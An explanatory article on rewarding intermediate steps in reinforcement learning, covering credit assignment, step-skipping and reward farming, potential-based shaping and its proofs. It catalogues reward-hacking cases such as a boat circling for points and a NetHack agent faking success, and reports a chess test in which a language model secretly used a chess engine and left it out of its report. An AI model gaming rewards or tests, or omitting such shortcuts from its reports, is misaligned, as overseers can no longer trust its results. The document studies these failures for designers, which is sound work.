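# Rewarding intermediate steps in reinforcement learning without inviting shortcuts

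## How a learner is rewarded, and why designers pay for intermediate steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the program so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Designers do not have to supply the correct action in advance, but they do have to decide what earns reward, and the program learns to do whatever earns it. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way and, since about 2022, large language models too.

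Many tasks come in stages. A language model works through lines of reasoning before it states an answer, and a robot has to open a cupboard before it can put a cup inside. The designer can reward only the finished task or reward the stages as well. A reward for only the finished task is easy to define, but a program can go a very long time without receiving it.

### States, actions and returns

The example throughout is a household task in which a robot arm must fully open a half-open drawer, put in an object lying beside it and close the drawer. Success earns a reward of 10, and an attempt lasts at most 500 moves. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets a simulated robot a very similar task, with the same three stages, the same move limit and a signal for success or failure at the end of each attempt. The half-open start and the reward of 10 are added here to help with the arithmetic.

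The *state* is the full situation at one moment, here the positions of the arm, the drawer and the object. A robot with cameras receives only an *observation*, which can omit part of the state. An *action* is one move. For the robots of Chen and colleagues, it is a small shift and rotation of the gripper plus a command to open or close it. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. In current systems, it is a neural network that gives every possible action a probability, and learning means changing the network's weights.

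The learner tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward of an attempt with later rewards counted at a discount. Counting from time t, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

which is the same as Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. In the drawer task γ is 0.99. If the robot succeeds on its 100th move, the return from the start is 10 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 3.7. If it succeeds only on the 500th, the return is about 0.07. The discount therefore favours finishing quickly, and rather strongly at this length.

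Two further quantities compare situations and moves. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state onward under a given policy. Write Q(s, a) for the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the drawer is fully open, and the policy is equally likely to grasp the object or knock it aside, neither of which earns any reward by itself. If the expected return is 6 after grasping and 2 after knocking, the value of the state is 4, and the advantage is +2 for grasping and −2 for knocking.

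So an unrewarded step can still be valuable. In principle, a learner with the true values would need no reward for opening the drawer, because the rise in value would be enough to guide it. But it has to estimate values from experience, and before its first success every return it has received is zero.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Researchers call a reward *sparse* when it is zero at almost every step, and *dense* when it varies at many steps or all of them. The trouble with a sparse reward is partly one of simple probability. Suppose a task has n required steps and the untrained policy gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. An attempt then succeeds with probability qⁿ, and the first success takes 1/qⁿ attempts on average:

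| Required steps | q = 50% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 24 | 1.4 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 38,000 | 2.7 |

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the chance of sampling a correct solution to a reasoning problem falls exponentially with the length of the chain. But the policy's skill at each step matters as much as the number of steps. A policy that is already competent at each step can find a success a hundred steps away, so designers usually begin with imitation of demonstrations, or with a pretrained language model, before they introduce rewards. They can also start with easier versions of the task and lengthen it gradually.

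Rewarding each correct step can make a long task much faster to learn. Suppose a task has ten steps and the learner has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If every correct step earns a reward, the learner needs about two attempts to find the first step, about two more to find the second, and so on, for a total of roughly 20. If only the completed task earns a reward, the learner needs about 1,024 attempts to see one success. The estimate of 20 is idealised because it assumes that a single reward is enough to make the learner repeat a step reliably. Even if each step takes several rewards to learn, the difficulties of the steps still add up instead of multiplying.

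*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) includes a theorem comparing how many samples a learner needs when it is rewarded only at the end and when it gets credit for the part of the answer before the first mistake. The theorem models reasoning as a tree with a fixed number of layers and one correct choice at each. With the reward at the end, a correct sample appears only when the policy chooses correctly at every layer. Giving partial credit requires locating the first mistake, which is trivial in the model but is most of the difficulty in real reasoning.

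Robot experiments suggest the same. Chen and colleagues compared a policy that only imitated demonstrations with one trained on the final success signal by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On nine tasks whose stages depend strongly on one another, imitation succeeded in 8.2% of trials and the final-reward policy in 7.1%. On their drawer task the figures were 14.0% and 12.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Neither policy succeeded on two of the nine tasks, building a block pyramid and stacking chairs. Training was limited to 200,000 moves per task, or 400 full-length attempts, so the results do not rule out that a final reward would have worked with far more practice.

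A policy that succeeds at the drawer task one time in eight receives reward fairly often, yet it still ended up no better than plain imitation. Finding the reward can't have been the only difficulty. The learner also has to work out which of several hundred moves led to it.

This is the *credit assignment* problem of determining which actions are responsible for a reward. The robot might bump the drawer, drop the object, pick it up again and finish on move 300. The simplest training rule credits every move in the attempt, so the fumble becomes more likely along with the useful moves. Over many attempts this error averages out, because fumbles occur more often in failures than in successes. But averaging it out takes more attempts, and the number needed rises with the length of the task.

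Discounting does not solve this, because it gives more credit to moves closer to the reward, whether or not they contributed more. In the 300-move attempt, the prize of 10 counts for about 0.5 at the first move and for the full 10 at the last, so the training signal for opening the drawer is a small fraction of the signal for closing it, although the task needs both. Better estimates of value help more, because a learner can compare the value before a move with the value after it, but it learns those estimates slowly when the reward is sparse.

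### A language model's answer as a sequence of actions

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Yang and colleagues describe how this fits the framework. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is appended to the old state to form the new one. The policy is the network's probabilities for the next token. An attempt ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the model usually receives no reward until then.

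Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 possible actions at each position, one for each token in its vocabulary. Random exploration would almost never produce a readable sentence, let alone a proof. Reinforcement learning works on language models because pretraining has already put most of the probability on sensible continuations, which moves the model well to the right in the table above.

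Developers nearly always set the discount to 1 for language models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, writes about 23,000 tokens on average for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At a discount of 0.99, a reward at the end of an answer that long would add practically nothing to the return at the beginning. With a discount of 1, the return at every token equals the final reward. Yang and colleagues note that a value slightly below 1 would favour shorter answers, and that hardly anyone has tried it.

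A single token is rarely a useful unit for judging reasoning. In work on mathematics, a *step* usually means a line or short passage of many tokens. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor, the natural unit is the *turn*, which consists of one message or tool call and the outside system's response. That response can be unpredictable and may reveal only part of the situation.

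The usual training algorithms are *policy-gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower that of actions with negative advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates each token's advantage using a second network that predicts value. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the second network and samples a group of answers to the same prompt. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, normally divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

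If two answers in a group of eight are correct and earn 1 each, the average is 0.25. Before the division, every token of a correct answer then has an advantage of +0.75 and every token of a wrong one −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the learner gets nothing from the group. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on this weakness. If each try succeeds with probability p, a group of K tries contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For the ten-step task at 50% per step, p is 1/1,024, so more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no success and be useless for learning.

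The credit problem remains even when a group contains a success. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then acts correctly for dozens of turns. GRPO penalises all of these actions equally. Zhang grants that this works reasonably well for a single piece of reasoning, where few tokens are critical decisions. Assigning credit is harder for agents, whose attempts have 10 to 100 or more turns and often over 100,000 tokens. For a 100-turn attempt with a pass-or-fail reward, Zhang puts the signal-to-noise ratio for each action at roughly a hundredth of the single-turn figure. This estimate comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the ratio falls as the number of turns grows.

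### What earns the reward, and what computes it

Two distinctions run through the literature, and they are independent of each other. One concerns what the reward is for. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, while a *process reward* is for an intermediate step. The other concerns how the number comes about. A fixed check computes a *verifiable reward*, for instance by comparing an answer with a known one. A *learned reward* comes from a trained model, often one fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. All four combinations exist:

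| | Verifiable | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | The final answer matches the known one; a program passes its tests | A model trained on human preferences scores the whole answer |
| **Process** | A sensor confirms that the drawer is fully open; a proof checker accepts a line | A process reward model scores each reasoning step; a vision model estimates a robot's progress |

Some developers also have a general-purpose language model grade the work, without training it specially to do so. This method belongs in the right-hand column because the grade is a model's judgement. Yang and colleagues list known biases of such judges, including a preference for longer answers.

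Rewards in the verifiable column are attractive because the check stays the same however hard the learner trains against it. But a test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of, and no mechanical check exists for most lines of an ordinary argument. Process rewards for reasoning have therefore relied heavily on learned scores, whose quality depends on how well the scoring model distinguishes good steps from those that merely look good.

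The case for rewarding intermediate steps is fairly strong, because reward arrives sooner and closer to the action that earned it. But somebody has to specify what counts as a good step, which takes knowledge of the task and often a lot of labelling. Yang and colleagues also argue that each added component of a reward gives the policy another way to cheat, and that sparse rewards are harder to cheat because they offer fewer ways. Such cheating is called *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose. In a staged task, a policy hacks its reward by skipping a required step or by collecting a step's reward without moving the task forward.

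## Skipping a step and farming a step's reward

A policy *skips* a step when it gains a later reward without doing a required earlier step. It *farms* a step's reward when it collects that reward, once or repeatedly, without advancing the task. Ordinary rewards can produce either failure in the drawer task.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 10 as soon as the drawer looks closed and then ends the attempt. The drawer starts half-open, so the robot can push it shut and leave the object outside. If the push takes 10 moves, the return is 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1, while doing the whole task in 100 moves returns only 3.7. Skipping is the better policy even for a robot that has mastered the task. A robot that is still learning will also find it much sooner, since it takes a single push. The same problem arises when the reward comes from camera images, because an unfinished scene can look like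 the goal.

Now suppose the 10 depends on real success, with the object inside, and the designer adds a bonus of 2 every time the drawer becomes fully open. The robot can spend all 500 moves opening and closing the drawer. If each cycle takes 20 moves and the first opening comes on move 10, the robot opens the drawer 25 times.

| Reward rule | What the robot does | Total reward | Return at γ = 0.99 |
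|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if the drawer looks closed | Does the whole task in 100 moves | 10 | 3.7 |
| 10 if the drawer looks closed | Pushes the empty drawer shut in 10 moves | 10 | 9.1 |
| 10 for success, 2 per opening | Does the whole task in 100 moves | 12 | 5.5 |
| 10 for success, 2 per opening | Opens and closes the drawer for 500 moves | 50 | 10.0 |

Without a discount, the agent can earn even more reward by opening and closing the drawer for 400 moves and doing the task in the last 100, for a total of 52. A designer who looked only at the success rate would see 100% and miss the repeated opening and closing.

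A designer would naturally try to prevent skipping by rewarding the missing step and farming by reducing step rewards, but sometimes no reward size prevents both. Suppose the faulty rule that gives 10 for a closed-looking drawer also gives a bonus each time the object goes in. Suppose too that the object goes in on move 60 and the drawer closes on move 100. The bonus has to exceed about 9.8 before the whole task earns more than pushing the empty drawer shut. But if the robot can take the object out and put it back every 40 moves, a bonus of only 4 is enough for it to earn more by doing so than by finishing promptly. The robot earns the most by skipping if the bonus is below about 5.5, and by farming if it is above that. The designer has to change what earns the reward, for instance by giving the 10 only if the object is inside.

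### When a loop beats finishing

Farming requires a loop, meaning a series of moves that brings the learner back to the state it started from with some reward gained on the way. Let L be the discounted reward from one pass round a loop of k moves. Repeating the loop forever returns

L + γᵏL + γ²ᵏL + … = L / (1 − γᵏ)

Farming is better than finishing when this sum is larger than the return from finishing, starting from the same state. For opening and closing the drawer, L is about 1.83 and k is 20, so farming returns about 10.0 and finishing returns about 5.5. Without a discount, the learner collects L as many times as the time limit allows. With neither a discount nor a time limit, any loop with a positive total reward eventually earns more than any finite return from finishing.

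In the drawer task, a robot that always finishes in 100 moves does better by finishing than by looping for the opening bonus, as long as the bonus is below about 0.9. If the robot succeeds only one time in eight, its expected return from trying is much lower, and the safe bonus falls to about 0.11. The loop is the better choice whenever it returns more than the robot can currently expect from trying to finish, so a bonus that is harmless for a skilled robot may trap the unskilled robot that needs it.

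A designer can also cap how many times each step is rewarded. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) does this for agents that must make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, starting with nothing. Twelve kinds of event earn a fixed reward, each up to a set number of times per attempt. For example, the first four logs earn 1 each, and the iron pickaxe earns 30 once. The rewards add up to at most 140, so an agent can't collect reward indefinitely by repeating steps. An agent that did everything except make the pickaxe would still collect 110 of the 140, a large share for an unfinished task, but finishing would always earn it more.

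### Documented cases

The classic example of farming comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which a learner had to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the learner for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the other half. If the reward were one point per metre of approach, a lap with a radius of 30 metres would earn about 60 points and leave the bicycle where it began. Circles of a certain size are also physically very stable for a bicycle, which made the loop easy to keep up.

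Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) simplify the problem to a row of states. Every move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this kind to step rewards that are not potential-based, which roughly means that moving away from the goal does not subtract what moving closer added.

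The boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is probably the best-known case. In the game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish a race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to hit three targets just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. According to OpenAI, finishing the course normally could not have earned as much.

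DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI, however, says the target points were the score itself and that progress round the course earned no direct reward, so the agent had little incentive to finish the course instead of circling. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 surprises from machine learning, adds that the agent probably would not have circled if there had been no lagoon or if the targets had been elsewhere. A designer cannot find such loops by reading the reward rule alone, because they also depend on the environment.

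One of the catalogue's cases comes from a set of small battles in the game StarCraft II, in which a separate learner controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Units of one species, the Protoss, regenerate their shields, so the learners could keep earning reward from the same unit as long as they didn't kill it. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led that work, told Dharna and colleagues that the learners passed up chances to kill these units, let their shields recover and then damaged them again.

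The catalogue's Minecraft case is an example of skipping a step. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) first trained a model to imitate human players, then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent found that it could click on an item in the game's recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory without using any materials, and the agent received the reward for obtaining it, even though the item was unusable. This hurt the agent's progress, because it could not make a real pickaxe with an unusable crafting table. The game did not register the glitch as a crafting event, so a reward tied to that event would not have been given.

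It is unclear how much harm this did. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers hypothesized phantom crafting was the main reason this agent failed to learn even the prerequisites of a pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, and attributes its failure to smelt iron to the pretrained model being too unlikely to smelt any by chance. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different runs.

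The shortcut did not appear when the researchers first gave the model extra practice at imitating the opening minutes of human games. That agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts. Later items earned larger rewards and required real tools, so an agent that could reach them lost more reward by faking a crafting table than it gained. An agent learns not to skip a step when a large later reward depends on really doing it and the agent is good enough to reach that reward. The empty drawer example has no later reward to discourage the shortcut.

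### When a skipped step is a fault

Designers usually describe a task by listing the steps that a person would take. Some of those steps are only a means to the result, and a learner that finds a shorter route has done well. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. It won the game, and Go players later adopted the idea. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. A reward for following the standard sequences would have discouraged it from replacing them.

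Other steps are part of the task, such as putting the object in the drawer. A useful test is whether the designer would be satisfied with the final situation if the step had never happened, and nobody who asked for the object to be put away would accept an empty drawer. Fully opening the drawer is less clear. If the object fits into a half-open drawer, opening it fully was probably only a means, and the robot should be free to skip it. If the designer wanted to test whether the drawer slides all the way, opening it fully was part of the task.

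The same test applies to another case from Dharna and colleagues. An agent in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon, had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it was credited with reaching her in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. It had in fact stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make monsters on the screen change appearance at random. Eventually a neighbouring monster looked like the Oracle, and the success check accepted it. The researchers might have admired a magic shortcut to the real Oracle, but this agent skipped the descent without ever meeting her.

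Other steps matter because they are evidence that the result can be trusted. A teacher sets an exercise to learn whether a pupil can do it, but a pupil can copy the right answer without doing the work. No one can tell from the final result alone that such a step is missing. Rewarding the pupil for showing the working does not fully solve this problem, because a learner may be able to earn that reward with padding.

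A chess experiment from November 2026 shows how much can depend on the kind of step involved. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an earlier test by Dean Valentine on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told the model that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The model could access Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. It used Stockfish in all 20 attempts, won 19, drew one and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

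Using the engine was sensible if the aim was to win, because choosing the moves unaided was only a means to that. But if the aim was to measure the model's ability, the evidence was its own choice of moves, which a win by Stockfish didn't show. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the tools around it as part of its ability. He added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't forbid the engine, but the model didn't use it in any of 5 attempts, and lost them all.

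He next tried 41 shorter wordings and ran the five most promising ones ten more times each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 in 10 runs. A linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge" reduced it only to 3 in 10. These samples are small, and 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, but the fall from 20 out of 20 is far too large to be chance.

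Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence that the model knowingly broke a rule, and that testers should distinguish knowingly breaking a rule from failing to infer an unstated one. Brendan Long replied that Hoang could try many wordings and see which one worked, whereas someone relying on a model needs to know beforehand that it will do what they meant. Both points seem right. Hoang's is about how to interpret the model's conduct, but Long's question of whether anyone can safely depend on the model matters more to a reward designer, because a training algorithm reinforces an unwanted shortcut whether or not the instructions were ambiguous.

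### Tampering and wrong goals

In *reward tampering*, the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the reward. A robot that jams a drawer's sensor so that it reads "closed" has tampered. Pushing an empty drawer shut is not tampering, because the sensor correctly reports a closed drawer and the designer's mistake was to reward that. The designer has to rewrite the reward rule to deal with the empty drawer, and protect the sensor to prevent jamming.

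Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual boundary between tampering and other reward hacking somewhat imprecise. If the state description includes the sensor's condition, a reward rule can penalise jamming the sensor like any other act. The hallucinating NetHack agent is close to this boundary because it used a legal move to change what the success check would detect.

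Skipping and farming differ from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the reward is correct but the policy learns a goal that only coincided with it during training. Suppose the correct drawer was always on the left in training. The robot may have learned to use whichever drawer is on the left, and it would then put the object in the wrong place in a kitchen where the correct drawer is elsewhere. It would earn nothing for this under the designer's rule, whereas a policy that skips or farms earns a high reward. Training in more varied kitchens would probably help, but a better reward for steps would not necessarily, since the policy did everything right in training.

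### How imperfect a step reward can be

Skalse and colleagues also give a formal definition of a hackable reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and J₂(π) its expected return under the *proxy*, the reward used in training. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

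J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, it is *unhackable*. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner.

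The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do. But a neural network can adjust its probabilities continuously. They also prove that, over all policies of this kind, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

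A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If the two directions differ even slightly, some small change in the frequencies raises the expected return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. A policy can make that change if its frequencies can shift slightly in every direction.

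So almost any imperfect step reward is hackable in this sense, even one that looks harmless. For example, a step reward might add 0.01 for opening the drawer, at most once per attempt. Without discounting, a policy that completes the task in 50% of attempts and does nothing in the rest has a true return of 5 and a proxy return of 5.005. A policy that completes it in 49.99% of attempts and only opens the drawer in the rest has a lower true return, 4.999, but a higher proxy return, 5.009. The loss is trivial, though, and the best policy under either reward is to complete the task every time.

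As this example suggests, the definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. They cite experiments with hand-made proxies in which hacking occurred in 5 of 9 settings. Sometimes the true and proxy returns rose together for a while before the true return collapsed, so good early results are weak evidence that a reward is safe. They advise restricting the set of policies or limiting how strongly training optimizes the proxy.

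*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the strict definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one based on a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For the drawer, the reference could be the imitation policy of Chen and colleagues, which succeeded in 14% of trials. A robot that opened and closed the drawer all day would fall below that and count as hacking, while the loss of 0.001 would not. This definition is closer to what a designer worries about, but it is lenient, because a robot that finished the task in 20% of trials and farmed the reward in the other 80% would pass.

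The strict theorem still allows step rewards that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, and potential-based shaping is one way to construct them.

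## Paying only for changes in a potential

Potential-based shaping starts with a number for every state, the *potential* Φ(s), which is usually a rough measure of how far along the task is. On each move from a state s to a state s′, the learner receives the task's own reward plus a shaping reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a reward when it makes a move that raises the potential, and a penalty of about the same size when it makes a move that lowers it again. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this extra reward, F, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks.

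For the drawer, let the potential be 0 at the start, 2 while the drawer is fully open with the object outside, and 5 once the object is inside. It falls back to 0 if the robot undoes a stage, and also when the attempt ends. The task's own reward is 10 for real success. A robot that opens the drawer on move 10, puts the object in on move 60 and closes the drawer on move 100 then receives these shaping rewards:

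| Move | What happens | Potential | Shaping reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | The robot pulls the drawer | stays at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The drawer is fully open | 0 to 2 | +1.98 |
| 11–59 | The robot fetches the object | stays at 2 | −0.02 |
| 60 | The object goes in | 2 to 5 | +2.95 |
| 61–99 | The robot pushes the drawer | stays at 5 | −0.05 |
| 100 | The drawer closes and the attempt ends | 5 to 0 | −5 |

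The discounted sum of the last column is exactly zero, so the attempt still returns 3.7. But the robot gets its first reward on move 10 instead of move 100.

Now suppose the robot opens the drawer on move 10 and starts closing it again on move 11. Opening earns 0.99 × 2 and closing costs 2, one move later. Their contributions to the return are

0.99⁹ × (0.99 × 2) − 0.99¹⁰ × 2 = 0

This is why F contains the discount. If opening earned the full 2, the penalty for closing would come one move later and count for slightly less, so every loop would yield a net reward of up to 0.018. Under the simple opening bonus, 500 moves of opening and closing returned 10.0. With the potential, they return 0, and finishing the task returns 3.7.

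The cancellation works for any series of moves. Over T moves, each potential along the way enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

A loop that starts at a potential of zero therefore returns zero. A loop of L moves that starts elsewhere returns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is −0.36 for a 20-move loop from the fully open drawer. If the starting potential were negative, the loop would return a small positive amount. The robot would still gain nothing by looping, because the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) by the end of the attempt whatever it does.

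Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used PPO to train agents to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. The agents could see only a small square around themselves. One group received a bonus for every move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. None of its 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test. Stepping back and forth between two squares earns about 2 from this bonus, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. When the same distances were used as a potential, 17 of 20 runs learned at least something.

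### Why the optimal policies stay the same

The proof, as Klassen sets it out, takes a few lines of algebra. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which breaks the return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the states s′ that the action may lead to. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again. The subtracted copy does not depend on the next action a′, so it can move inside the maximum:

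Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two middle terms are the shaping reward. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When the discount is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action value of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

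The same subtraction applies to any policy, not only an optimal one. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. It also preserves advantages. In the earlier example of grasping the object or knocking it aside, a potential of 2 for the fully open drawer lowers the expected returns from 6 and 2 to 4 and 0, but the advantages are still +2 and −2.

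### What a designer who knows nothing can safely add

The second half of the theorem is that no other form of shaping reward has this guarantee. If a shaping reward does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some environment and base reward, every policy that is optimal with the shaping is suboptimal without it. Ng, Harada and Russell add the condition that the designer knows the states and actions but assumes nothing else about the environment, including which actions lead where.

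If two routes from the same state earn different amounts of shaping reward, the shaping can make the learner choose the wrong one. This happens when the base reward favours the route with less shaping reward, but by slightly less than the difference in shaping. Only potentials rule this out, because Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that if every endless route from a given state earns the same discounted total, the reward must come from a bounded potential. They compare this to physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill against gravity depends on the heights of the two ends and not on the path.

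Designers usually know something about which transitions are possible. Someone who builds a maze may be unsure where the walls are but knows that the agent can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues show that changes in a potential remain the only safe addition to the reward even when the designer can rule out some transitions. This holds if, wherever a state has two possible successors, the environment might still let the agent choose between them.

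With full knowledge of the environment, a designer can choose other bonuses that are harmless, such as a small enough opening bonus for a skilled robot. But the designer has to check this for each task, even if the bonus is given only once per attempt. A one-time milestone bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which course of action is best (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026). Suppose the object fits into the half-open drawer and the robot can finish in 90 moves without opening it further. This route returns 4.1, against 3.7 for opening the drawer fully and finishing in 100 moves. A single bonus of 2 for opening the drawer fully raises the longer route's return to 5.5, making it the better choice. With the potential, the shaping rewards on each route add up to zero, so the robot should still take the shorter one.

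### The end of an attempt

The sum over T moves includes a term, γᵀΦ(s_T), that depends on where the attempt ends. In theory, a discounted task can continue forever in its final state, where the learner loses (1 − γ)Φ on every further move, and these losses eventually cancel the term. Without a discount, waiting in the final state earns Φ − Φ = 0 per move, so the term remains. The designer then has to set the final state's potential to zero, which makes the learner give back all the potential it has built up when it makes its last move.

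A nonzero potential in the final state does no harm if every undiscounted attempt ends in that same state, since it adds the same amount to every return. But when attempts can end in different states, it can make the learner prefer the wrong one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns no reward, but its potential is 1,000. Entering the second earns 100, and its potential is 10. Without discounting, and leaving out the potential of the previous state, the learner gets 1,000 for entering the first state and only 110 for entering the second, which is the better outcome.

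Discounting does not help here, because training programs stop at the final state and never simulate the endless wait. In this example, the learner prefers the wrong ending at any discount factor above about 0.1. Grześ concludes that the potential must be zero wherever an attempt stops, including when time runs out. If the robot reaches move 500 with the object in an open drawer, it must lose the 5 it earned.

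### Flags in order

The 1999 paper also shows how to turn subgoals into a potential. In its example, the learner moves on a grid and must visit four numbered flags in order, then go to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, rewards are not discounted, and 20% of the time the learner moves in a random direction. The state includes the number of flags collected so far, a simple case of a reward with memory.

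A good potential for this task is an estimate of the value, which is minus the number of moves still to go. Suppose the whole trip takes about t moves and its five legs are about equally long. A learner with n flags is on average halfway along the next leg, so it has about (5 − n − 0.5)/5 of the trip left:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after the fourth. Collecting each flag earns a shaping reward of 10. Returning to a collected flag earns nothing, because n stays the same. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that shaping helped the learner find its way through the series of goals faster.

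The learner can tell from the potential which flag-collecting moves are progress, but the base task makes the flags compulsory. If the learner could end the attempt by walking straight to the goal, the shortest walk would be optimal with or without shaping.

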